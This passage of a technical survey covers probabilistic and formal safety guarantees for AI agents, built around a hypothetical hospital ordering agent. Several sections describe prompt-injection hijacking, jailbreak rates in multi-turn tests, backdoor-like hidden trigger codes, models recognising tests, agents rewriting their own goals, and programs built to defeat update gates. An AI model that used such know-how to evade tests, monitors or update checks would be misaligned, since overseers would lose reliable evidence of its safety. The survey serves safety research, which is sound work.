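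ProbGuard also assumes that the agent's next step depends only on the facts its model records. An agent that becomes careless after many successful orders would break this assumption if the model doesn't track past successes. A learned Markov chain describes how one agent usually behaves, so it is of little use for predicting what the agent will do after a malicious email takes control of it. The worst-case calculation for the two suppliers covers a hijacked agent, but someone must first list the available choices and their probabilities.

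### Whether the world model is true

Every probability in this section describes a model, so its usefulness depends on how well the model matches the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this dependence explicit by defining a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee relative to the model and the specification. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

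The paper grades each component on a scale. At the lower levels, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up, it is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and above that, a model proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read. A supermartingale certificate would rank near the top of the verifier scale, but it would not improve the world model it relies on.

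The paper also gives a way to account for a faulty world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the hospital's model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any day. A perfect proof then guarantees only about a 69% chance of a safe year. Reducing the calculated risk inside the model from 0.001 to 0.0001 would hardly improve that guarantee.

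In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that models of the physical world will not be good enough for strong guarantees in the near future. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but did not prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

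Risks are even harder to calculate in biology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an AI system that verifies whether the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

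In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds raises the related objection that the framework replaces the problem of showing that an AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers study specific threats directly.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the best reply, which is that a model can be correct without being precise. An engineer who can't predict a temperature may still know that it will stay below 50 degrees. A model that includes everything that could really happen, along with some things that could not, is a sound over-approximation, and any safety proof about it also holds in reality. The hospital's shield uses this idea when it allows for any surcharge up to 10%, without predicting what a supplier will charge. Such a model also doesn't need complete data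 about the starting conditions.

Ammann also disagrees that the only options are certainty and mere estimates, since one can prove that a probability is at most 1%. Dickson accepts that rough estimates of failure rates are a reasonable aim, but finds them much less interesting, because a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is still a disaster.

Over-approximation works when somebody can state a limit that is true and useful. For example, a supplier's contract can cap a surcharge. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests a narrower goal for DNA machines, proving that they cannot make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. But nobody knows how to write a comparable limit for the effect of a chatbot's message on public opinion, or for the harm from a virus unlike any known one. A model that allows every possible effect would be sound, but a verifier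 using it could approve almost nothing. So Dickson is right about many of the most serious threats, though the defenders are right about a good number of narrower ones.

Another reply, from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to stop it. This doesn't seem to follow, because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, while the AI system needs only one that works. The system's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form that no human can audit.

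Finally, the paper replies that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps regulators who want to challenge an assumption, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the main attempt to put the framework into practice. Ammann, who directs it, says the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), ARIA planned a single large award for the machine-learning research, including work on AI systems that estimate probabilities relative to a world model.

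ARIA has since cancelled that part of the programme. In the new plan, from May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme's aim is now to make society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices.

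Neither reason implies that world models are infeasible, and the programme still funds research into languages for describing uncertain physical systems. But the new order of work fits Dickson's argument fairly well. World models are easiest to write for software, and AI has recently greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about software. The political reason may matter more in the long run, because a gatekeeper protects only against AI systems whose developers agree to use one.

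### Scoring the model against events

The hospital can at least check whether its world model keeps making good predictions. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for this. "Alignment" here means how well a model matches the system it describes, and doesn't refer to an AI system's values. Before each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next state. After the step, the monitor scores the prediction against what happened.

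One option is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the predicted probability, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose the hospital's model predicts a 10% chance of a surcharge on each order:

- An order without a surcharge scores 0.1² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02.
- An order with a surcharge scores (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9² = 1.62.
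- If suppliers really add surcharges to 30% of orders, the average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50.

A model that correctly predicted 30% would average 0.42, and no other prediction can do better, so a score of 0.50 means little by itself. Henzinger and colleagues also provide a monitor that compares two models, such as the hospital's current model and a more cautious one. It reports a range for the average difference between the models' expected scores. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the range is correct at every step of the run, so the hospital can check it after each order without increasing the chance of being misled.

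The researchers tested the monitor on eight standard examples, comparing altered models with the true one. When they severely distorted the probabilities, the monitor identified the worse model after an average of 29 to 52 observations, depending on the example. When they added only slight noise, it gave no verdict within 1,000 observations on three of the eight. The monitor takes about a quarter of a millisecond per step, even with a million possible outcomes.

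Some mismatches matter more than others, so another version gives extra weight to chosen events. If a proof depends on the system never leaving a certain set of states, a single departure matters more than many small errors elsewhere. For the hospital, one surcharge of 12% refutes the assumption that surcharges never exceed 10%, without any statistics.

Once the monitor finds a mismatch, the hospital needs a safe response. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a trustworthy backup system, because simply switching off the main one can be dangerous. The hospital's backup could reorder essential items from a fixed list at agreed prices, so that wards don't run out of saline while engineers repair the model.

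The monitor needs to observe the system's full state, and its score covers only what has happened so far. A model may predict well on familiar orders and badly on the first order from a new supplier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) suggests tracking how reliable a model is in each part of the environment. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and forklifts use the route. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has better data. This is a research proposal rather than a working system.

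Average scores are also poor at detecting wrong predictions about rare events. Suppose the hospital's model predicts uncaught price errors on 1 order in 100,000, but they occur on 1 in 10,000. The expected Brier scores of the two rates differ by less than 0.00000002, which the monitor could not detect in a year of 73,000 orders. Counting the errors would work better, because about seven would occur in an average year, while the model predicts fewer than one. But the hospital would have to find them through audits, after it had already placed the orders at the wrong prices.

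## Bounding how often a model breaks a rule

The calculation for misread prices used two rates: the model misreads 1 price in 1,000, and the check misses 1 misreading in 100. Nobody can determine such rates by inspecting a language model, so the hospital has to estimate them, usually by testing.

### When every test is clean

The calculation behind the 4,606 simulated days also gives a bound at 95% confidence. If the model breaks a rule with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is at most e^(−pn). When p is 3/n or higher, this chance is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the model passes all n tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

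| Rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Some services need the failure rate in the last row. For example, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) recommends a certified failure rate of about 1 in a billion for a system that handles 10 requests a second. At that rate, the system would fail about once every three years. Computers can run tests in parallel, but at one cent each, three billion tests would cost 30 million dollars.

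### When some tests fail

Suppose the model misreads 10 prices in 10,000 test quotes. The Clopper-Pearson method, from 1934, gives a range for the true rate. Let X be the number of misreadings in 10,000 quotes. The ends of the 95% interval are the rates that satisfy these equations:

- Lower end: the probability that X ≥ 10 is 2.5%.
- Upper end: the probability that X ≤ 10 is 2.5%.

The interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%, or from about half the observed rate to nearly double. Roughly the same uncertainty led to the earlier range of 31% to 77% for the yearly chance of an uncaught error.

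With no failures, the upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the two-sided method uses half of its 5% error for the lower end. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the lower end stays at zero until a failure occurs, and the bounds then jump.

The same 10 misreadings are the hospital's only evidence about the check. If the check catches all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of misreadings. To show that it misses at most 1%, it must catch 299 misreadings without missing one. At 1 misreading per 1,000 quotes, that takes about 300,000 quotes, as many as it would take to test the model and the check together. The hospital could save time by corrupting prices on purpose, but artificial errors may be easier for the check to catch than real ones.

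### Conversations of several turns

A model may refuse a harmful question asked alone but answer it in the middle of a conversation. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a framework called C3LLM to calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals for whole conversations. For each of 68 scenarios about cybercrime or chemical and biological harm, they collected 100 questions related to a harmful goal and linked those with similar meanings.

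A test conversation can follow these links at random, as in a Markov chain. Other versions pick questions freely and occasionally add jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), or choose each question based on whether the model refused the last one. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each combination of scenario and version, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives the median 95% intervals for catastrophic responses in the cybercrime scenarios.

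| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Linked questions that end close to the harmful goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous but far too few to show that it is safe. Nova Premier had no failures, but its interval of 0–7.1% still includes a failure rate of about 1 in 14 conversations.

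The intervals also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful answer, more tests will not reveal it. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* points out that learned evaluators can also make the results depend on one another, which invalidates a calculation that assumes independence.

Multiplying separate lower bounds for each turn instead gives a bound that weakens as the conversation gets longer, falling from 99% for one turn to 60.5% over 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) treats turns within one type of conversation separately from moves between types, and reports a lower bound about twice the one obtained by multiplying per-turn bounds.

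### BEAVER: adding up probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a verifier with access to these probabilities can add them up instead of sampling answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one prompt at a time.

Suppose a supplier asks the hospital's agent who an order is for. BEAVER starts with an empty answer and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one. After a few steps, it might have this record:

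- "Ward 7", a complete answer that obeys the records rule, has probability 85%.
- A complete answer that names a patient has probability 5%.
- All the unfinished answers together have probability 10%.

The chance of a violation is therefore between 5% and 15%. These bounds have no sampling error and are correct no matter when the verifier stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that extending the most probable answer first resolves everything above a chosen probability in the fewest runs of the model. Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree of answers but steer towards harmful ones. Their method gives only a lower bound on the chance of harm, so it can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

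Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks (leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text) had 300 prompts, many of them adversarial. They called a prompt risky if the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time. For Llama 3.3 70B on the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 279 of the 300 prompts as risky, while a verifier that sampled answers certified 34 with the same budget. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

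They also sampled written reasoning from two models and applied BEAVER to the answers that followed. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, and someone reading only the reasoning would miss these failures.

BEAVER is still far from proving a rate of 1 in 100,000. Even for Qwen3-4B, the model that did best on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds on the chance of a non-toxic answer were 68.4% and 90.8%, 22 percentage points apart. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, about one or two sentences, and the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length.

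### Lumos: describing the prompts

Each of BEAVER's bounds covers one prompt. To cover many, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a larger collection, counted the risky ones and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the email task were risky for every model. Such a result means little unless readers know exactly how the researchers chose the prompts.

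*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program starts with a graph of related things. The hospital's graph could link suppliers to the items they sell, the currencies they use and the ways they write prices. For each test, the program independently draws a random part of the graph and turns it into a prompt. It then passes the results to a method such as Clopper-Pearson. An auditor can read the program to see what the bound covers, and change one part without rewriting the rest.

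Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, on driving scenes. When the scene showed a right turn in the rain, the model gave incorrect or unsafe responses at least 90% of the time. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

### Failures too rare to sample

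*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

They use importance sampling to measure such risks more efficiently. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It can still underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the real model does produce.

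Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to prompts that nobody has tried. They measure the chance that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, then study how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the hospital finds that the worst of 100 prompts typically leaks a record with probability 10^(−4), and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^(−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase:

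| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's chance of a leak |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest chances. They tested the method on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

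These estimates are useful warnings, but they have no confidence bound, so they can't replace the rates in a probabilistic proof. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* also notes that the trend may mostly reflect how harmfulness varies across the prompts in a dataset, which would make it less a property of the model.

### Estimating risk from inside the network

Suppose an agent leaks records only when a message contains a particular 20-digit code. Testers will almost certainly not guess the code, and extrapolating from their results will not reveal the risk. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating the chance of bad behaviour without finding an input that triggers it.

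*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses a much simpler problem, estimating the chance that a small transformer chooses one particular next token. One of its methods records the network's internal activity on n inputs and splits each record into a part that favours the token and a part that contains everything else. Pairing every part of the first kind with every part of the second turns 1,000 records into a million. This extrapolation outperformed ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still.

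The recombined records are realistic only if the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption tends to make the estimates too high for rare events. They propose using a series of thresholds instead. If a tenth of cases pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for six thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million. Their method was often more accurate on transformers with one to four layers, but the older method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. A hospital worried about leaks might reasonably prefer the estimate that errs high.

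*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes applying thresholds to models without access to their internals, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers estimated the chance of extremely long answers with as few as 200 tests. Thresholds suit length because it is easy to measure how close an answer is to the limit, but closeness to leaking a patient record is harder to define.

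The Alignment Research Center has since moved to theory. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, its researchers conjecture that a method using a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) pursues this idea for simple networks with random weights. Applying it to trained networks and real-world inputs is still an open problem, so the hospital can't yet use this approach to look for a hidden code.

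### When the inputs change

Every bound from random tests assumes that the inputs in deployment resemble those in the tests. If no input is more than r times as common in deployment as in the tests, the failure rate in deployment is at most r times the tested bound, but r can be enormous.

Suppose 1 test quote in 200,000 writes three thousand dollars as "3.000,00", which the model always reads as 3 dollars. If the model makes no other mistakes, its error rate is below 1 in 100,000, and it has a 22% chance of passing 300,000 tests. Then a new supplier who writes every price this way wins a tenth of the hospital's orders. The format is now 20,000 times as common as in the tests, and the model misreads about 20 prices a day.

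An attacker can cause more failures by finding an input that fails and sending only that input. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without adversarial intent, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. In the cybercrime conversations, changing how the questioner chose questions raised Claude Sonnet 4's interval from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7%.

The agent's choices can also raise the rate. Suppose it collects ten quotes for each order and buys the cheapest. It will nearly always choose a quote whose price it has misread as far too low, so the error rate per order is almost ten times the rate per quote. A test that measured only how well the model reads quotes would miss this increase.

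Moon and Varshney therefore rank guarantees over a stated input distribution below guarantees that cover every possible action. The proof of the spending rule covers every possible action, so it needs no estimate of r.

If a model recognises tests, three billion clean tests would bound only how often it breaks the rule when it detects a test, even if the inputs are otherwise realistic. Agarwal's result on finite evidence implies that more tests of the same kind cannot rule out that the model recognises them.

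### Evidence from real use

The most useful additional evidence would be audits of real orders. If the hospital picks 10 at random each day after the agent has placed them, the agent can't tell in advance which orders will be checked. A year of clean audits would cover 3,650 orders and show that the error rate was below about 1 in 1,200. This bound is much weaker than 1 in 100,000, which would take four years of clean audits of every order, but it applies to the agent's actual work.

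Audits can also cast doubt on the bound from the tests. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a year of 3,650 audits would have less than a 4% chance of finding an error. A single misread price would therefore be good evidence that the tests had missed something.

Before release, developers can make tests more realistic by drawing them from past use or a small trial. Eshra and colleagues describe a "deployment simulation" in which OpenAI estimates how often models misbehave in conversations like those in real use, though the estimates become imprecise for very rare events. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest-risk queries during live use and updating the forecast as they arrive. Developers could also train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones. If the classifier can do so, the model might be able to as well, but a classifier's failure is weaker evidence that the model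 would fail, because the model may detect signs that the classifier misses.

The hospital can protect itself against a changing mix of inputs by testing each price format separately. If every format has an error rate below 1 in 100,000, so does any mixture of them. For 20 formats, the hospital would need about 600,000 tests of each without an error to be 95% confident that all 20 error rates are below that limit. Ordinary software could then send any quote in an unlisted format to a person. This would have stopped the new supplier's first "3.000,00" quote before the agent could order anything at 3 dollars.

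## Keeping a guarantee when the system is updated or rewrites itself

A run of 300,000 tests without a failure bounds the error rate of only the version tested. If the hospital installs a new version, it has to run the tests again, because even a little further training on one task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Whether the hospital must also redo its proofs depends on what changed.

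### Renewing the proofs

The hospital's engineers first need a record of what each result depends on. It might look like this:

| Change | Results that still hold | Results to renew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new language model | The spending and stop rules, whose proofs allow any action | Error rates from tests, and the assumption that the model eventually proposes every essential order |
| A supplier who may add 12% instead of 10% | The stop rule | The shield for the spending rule |
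| A new action that sends email attachments | The spending rule, if attachments can't place orders | The records rule |
| A new version of the ordering software | The model's error rate in reading prices | Every proof about the software |

A refinement proof can shorten the work in the last row, although rules that compare several runs may still need a fresh proof.

A proof about the new version usually assumes that the system starts fresh, but the engineers have to update a system that is already running. Suppose the hospital updates the software at 3 p.m., when the agent has spent 8,000 dollars that day. If the new ledger starts at zero, the agent can spend another 10,000 and bring the day's total to 18,000, even though both versions have correct proofs.

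A proof about the handover is still missing. If the software copies the ledger total L, then A ≤ L ≤ 10,000 holds after the handover because it held before. If the new version also lowers the limit to 7,000 dollars, copying L is not enough, because the day's spending is already over the new limit. The simplest solution is to switch at midnight.

The other rules also have state that must carry over to the new monitor. If a stop command is in force, the new monitor has to start in its Halted state. Each waiting request has to keep its original time. Otherwise, a hospital that updated its software every evening would restart the 24-hour deadline each time, and a ward could wait for saline forever without the monitor reporting a violation.

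### Why approvals do not accumulate

For some properties the hospital has no proof and relies on tests or expert review. Suppose each update preserves such a property with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of 100 updates preserve it is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If each update independently has a 99% chance of preserving the property, the chance that the property survives 69 updates is about half. A reviewer who is 99% confident in each update can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still expect the property to fail eventually.

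Failures in real updates are not independent, because the same blind spot may affect many reviews. Even so, the chance that at least one update fails is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure. For 100 updates, this bound is 1% if each has a 0.01% chance of failing, but it rises to 100%, which makes it useless, if each has a 1% chance.

If the updates never stop, any fixed failure rate above zero eventually pushes this bound over the limit. The hospital could instead allow 0.5% for the first update, 0.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time, which keeps the total below 1%. But the twentieth update would then need a failure chance of about 1 in 100 million, which is far too low for testing to confirm.

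Proofs don't become less reliable in this way as updates accumulate. If the checker is sound, 100 correct proofs are as reliable as one. A fault in the checker could affect any of them, but fixing it once fixes it for every later update.

### A proof before every rewrite

The arithmetic becomes more worrying when a system writes its own successors, because it may produce them much faster than people can review them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, deals with this by requiring a proof before every rewrite. The machine runs its current program alongside a proof searcher. When the searcher proves that a rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine carries it out. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the searcher.

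The proof compares the rewrite with all the machine's alternatives, including waiting for a better rewrite, so the machine doesn't need a separate argument about whether to keep looking.

Requiring a proof before accepting a rewrite blocks many good rewrites, because they have no proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a rewrite raises the score requires proving that the old program scores 0, which may mean proving that it runs forever. No sound proof system can prove every true statement of that kind, so the requirement will reject infinitely many real improvements.

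*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that today's self-improving systems have mostly replaced proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code that surrounds a language model and depends on external benchmarks to judge the result. Its approvals of individual rewrites therefore do not add up to a guarantee over a series of them.

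### The Löbian obstacle

A system that requires a proof before approving a successor has trouble approving one that reasons as well as it does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let T be a proof system that includes arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Its proof uses three facts about T:

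1. If T proves P, then T proves □P, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
2. T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
3. T proves that if □P, then □□P.

It also uses a self-referential sentence S, constructed in T to be equivalent to □S → P. Now suppose T proves □P → P.

- T proves S → (□S → P), by the definition of S. Facts 1 and 2 then give □S → □(□S → P).
- Fact 3 gives □S → □□S. Combining the two with fact 2 gives □S → □P.
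- By the supposition, □P → P, so T proves □S → P.
- That is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By fact 1, T proves □S, and therefore P.

Suppose the hospital lets its agent design a replacement. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is good, meaning that no patient record leaves the hospital. The replacement follows the same rule with the same T.

Before installing the replacement, the agent must prove that all the replacement's actions will be good. It doesn't know what those actions will be, only that the replacement will take an action b only after proving Good(b) in T. To conclude that b is good, the agent needs to prove □Good(b) → Good(b) in T for every b, where □ means "provable in T". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Good(b) for every b, including "email the patient database to a stranger". So if T proves only true statements, the agent can't justify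 the replacement this way.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent can't affirm the soundness of its own reasoning even before it is replaced. It therefore couldn't affirm the soundness of an exact copy of itself, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the replacement being cleverer.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ includes the assumption that everything T₄ proves is true. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after five generations the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor in this way.

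Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions that avoid the decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But these sequences are specially built, so they don't show that an agent could approve whatever better design it happened to discover.

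Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including ones widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when agents can form sentences like S. It presents two logics that avoid the problem. Avoiding it requires giving up some familiar principle of reasoning, since the three facts above are enough to derive Löb's theorem.

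*Working through a small tiling result* traces the failure to requiring one proof of limited length to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted. It suggests checking each successor when it appears. This looks like the most practical remedy, though the agent must repeat the work for every successor.

Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. The aim is to find properties that "tile". *Seeking Collaborators* defines a set of properties as tiling if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that self-modification won't change it. But if an agent accepts a small chance of error in each generation, the risk accumulates, as in the example of the 100 updates.

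*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) expresses doubt that the logical approach was worth the effort. It considers an agent's proofs about its environment no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the agent has to assume prior probabilities for what it might observe. This argument is fair for claims about patients or suppliers, but much less persuasive for claims about software, because a model of software can be nearly exact.

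The hospital can easily avoid this obstacle. People who trust T can approve the replacement themselves, because they can assume that T is sound. And if every order still passes through the verified ordering software, keeping the spending rule doesn't depend on the replacement's reasoning. The obstacle affects systems that must rely on a successor's judgement because nothing else checks its actions.

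### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether an agent able to change its own goals would want to do so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the hospital's agent wants to prevent shortages and can rewrite its goals.

- If it judges each future by the goals it would have then, it will choose goals that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as rating every outcome as perfect.
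- If it judges by its present goals but ignores how a rewrite would change its later choices, it may rewrite its goals by accident.
- If it judges by its present goals and takes those later choices into account, it will reject a rewrite that makes it care only about low prices, because it can predict that more shortages would follow.

The theorem about keeping goals covers the last agent. Any rewrite this agent chooses is at least as good, judged by its current goals, as not rewriting itself. The theorem assumes that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the agent's goals and its beliefs about the world depend only on external actions and observations, not on the rewrites themselves. A supplier who offered a discount to any agent that changed its goals would break the second assumption.

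Real agents make mistakes, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that the theorem fails for agents of limited rationality. If an agent sometimes chooses a slightly worse action, it may choose a slightly worse successor, which then chooses a worse one still, and the loss can grow exponentially. The theorem is best understood as a reason why a very capable agent might protect its goals, not as a guarantee about today's language models.

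### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

An automated gate could decide which updates to accept, whatever the agent wants. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement (completeness) and nothing else (soundness). They score programs as before, giving 1 to a program that halts and outputs 1, and 0 to any other.

Let p be the current program, which outputs 0 and so scores 0. The candidate update q works as follows:

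1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own description in this way. If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

For the gate alone, this is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. The construction adds an explicit program that defeats the gate, and it extends to an easier task, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. The list could start with a program that outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 if the gate doesn't, followed by endless copies of p. The first program is an improvement only if the gate doesn't select it, and the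 copies of p are never improvements, so the gate fails whatever it selects.

Even a randomised gate that always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on each proposal is impossible. An ordinary program could turn it into a perfect gate, which cannot exist, by working through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculating how often the gate accepts, and following the majority.

Keeping the gate's code secret helps against an attacker who needs the code to write q, but q still exists. A system that makes many proposals may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from the ones it has seen. This is probably the larger danger in practice, since it requires no self-reference.

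The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because the person isn't a program in the model. It also doesn't apply to a gate that gives up completeness. If the hospital's gate accepts an update only with a proof that the spending rule still holds, it handles q like any other update and rejects it without a valid proof.

### Recovering a guarantee with time limits

Moser and colleagues also show how to restore soundness and completeness by limiting the search. The gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and counts it as successful only if it outputs 1 within that time. Because the gate considers at most B proposals and limits the time for generating each one, it can try them all. If any proposal within these limits beats the current program on the time-limited score, the gate finds one that does, and it never accepts one that doesn't.

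The program q no longer causes a problem. To decide what to output, q would have to run the gate, which itself runs candidates for up to T steps. So q can't finish within T steps, and it scores 0. Moser and colleagues checked this result and both impossibility theorems in Lean.

The guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and a series of approved updates can raise that score while making the system worse. Moser and colleagues construct such a series using six tasks, each with a time limit. The time-limited score counts the tasks that the program completes correctly within the limit, and the true score also counts those it completes correctly after the limit.

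| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
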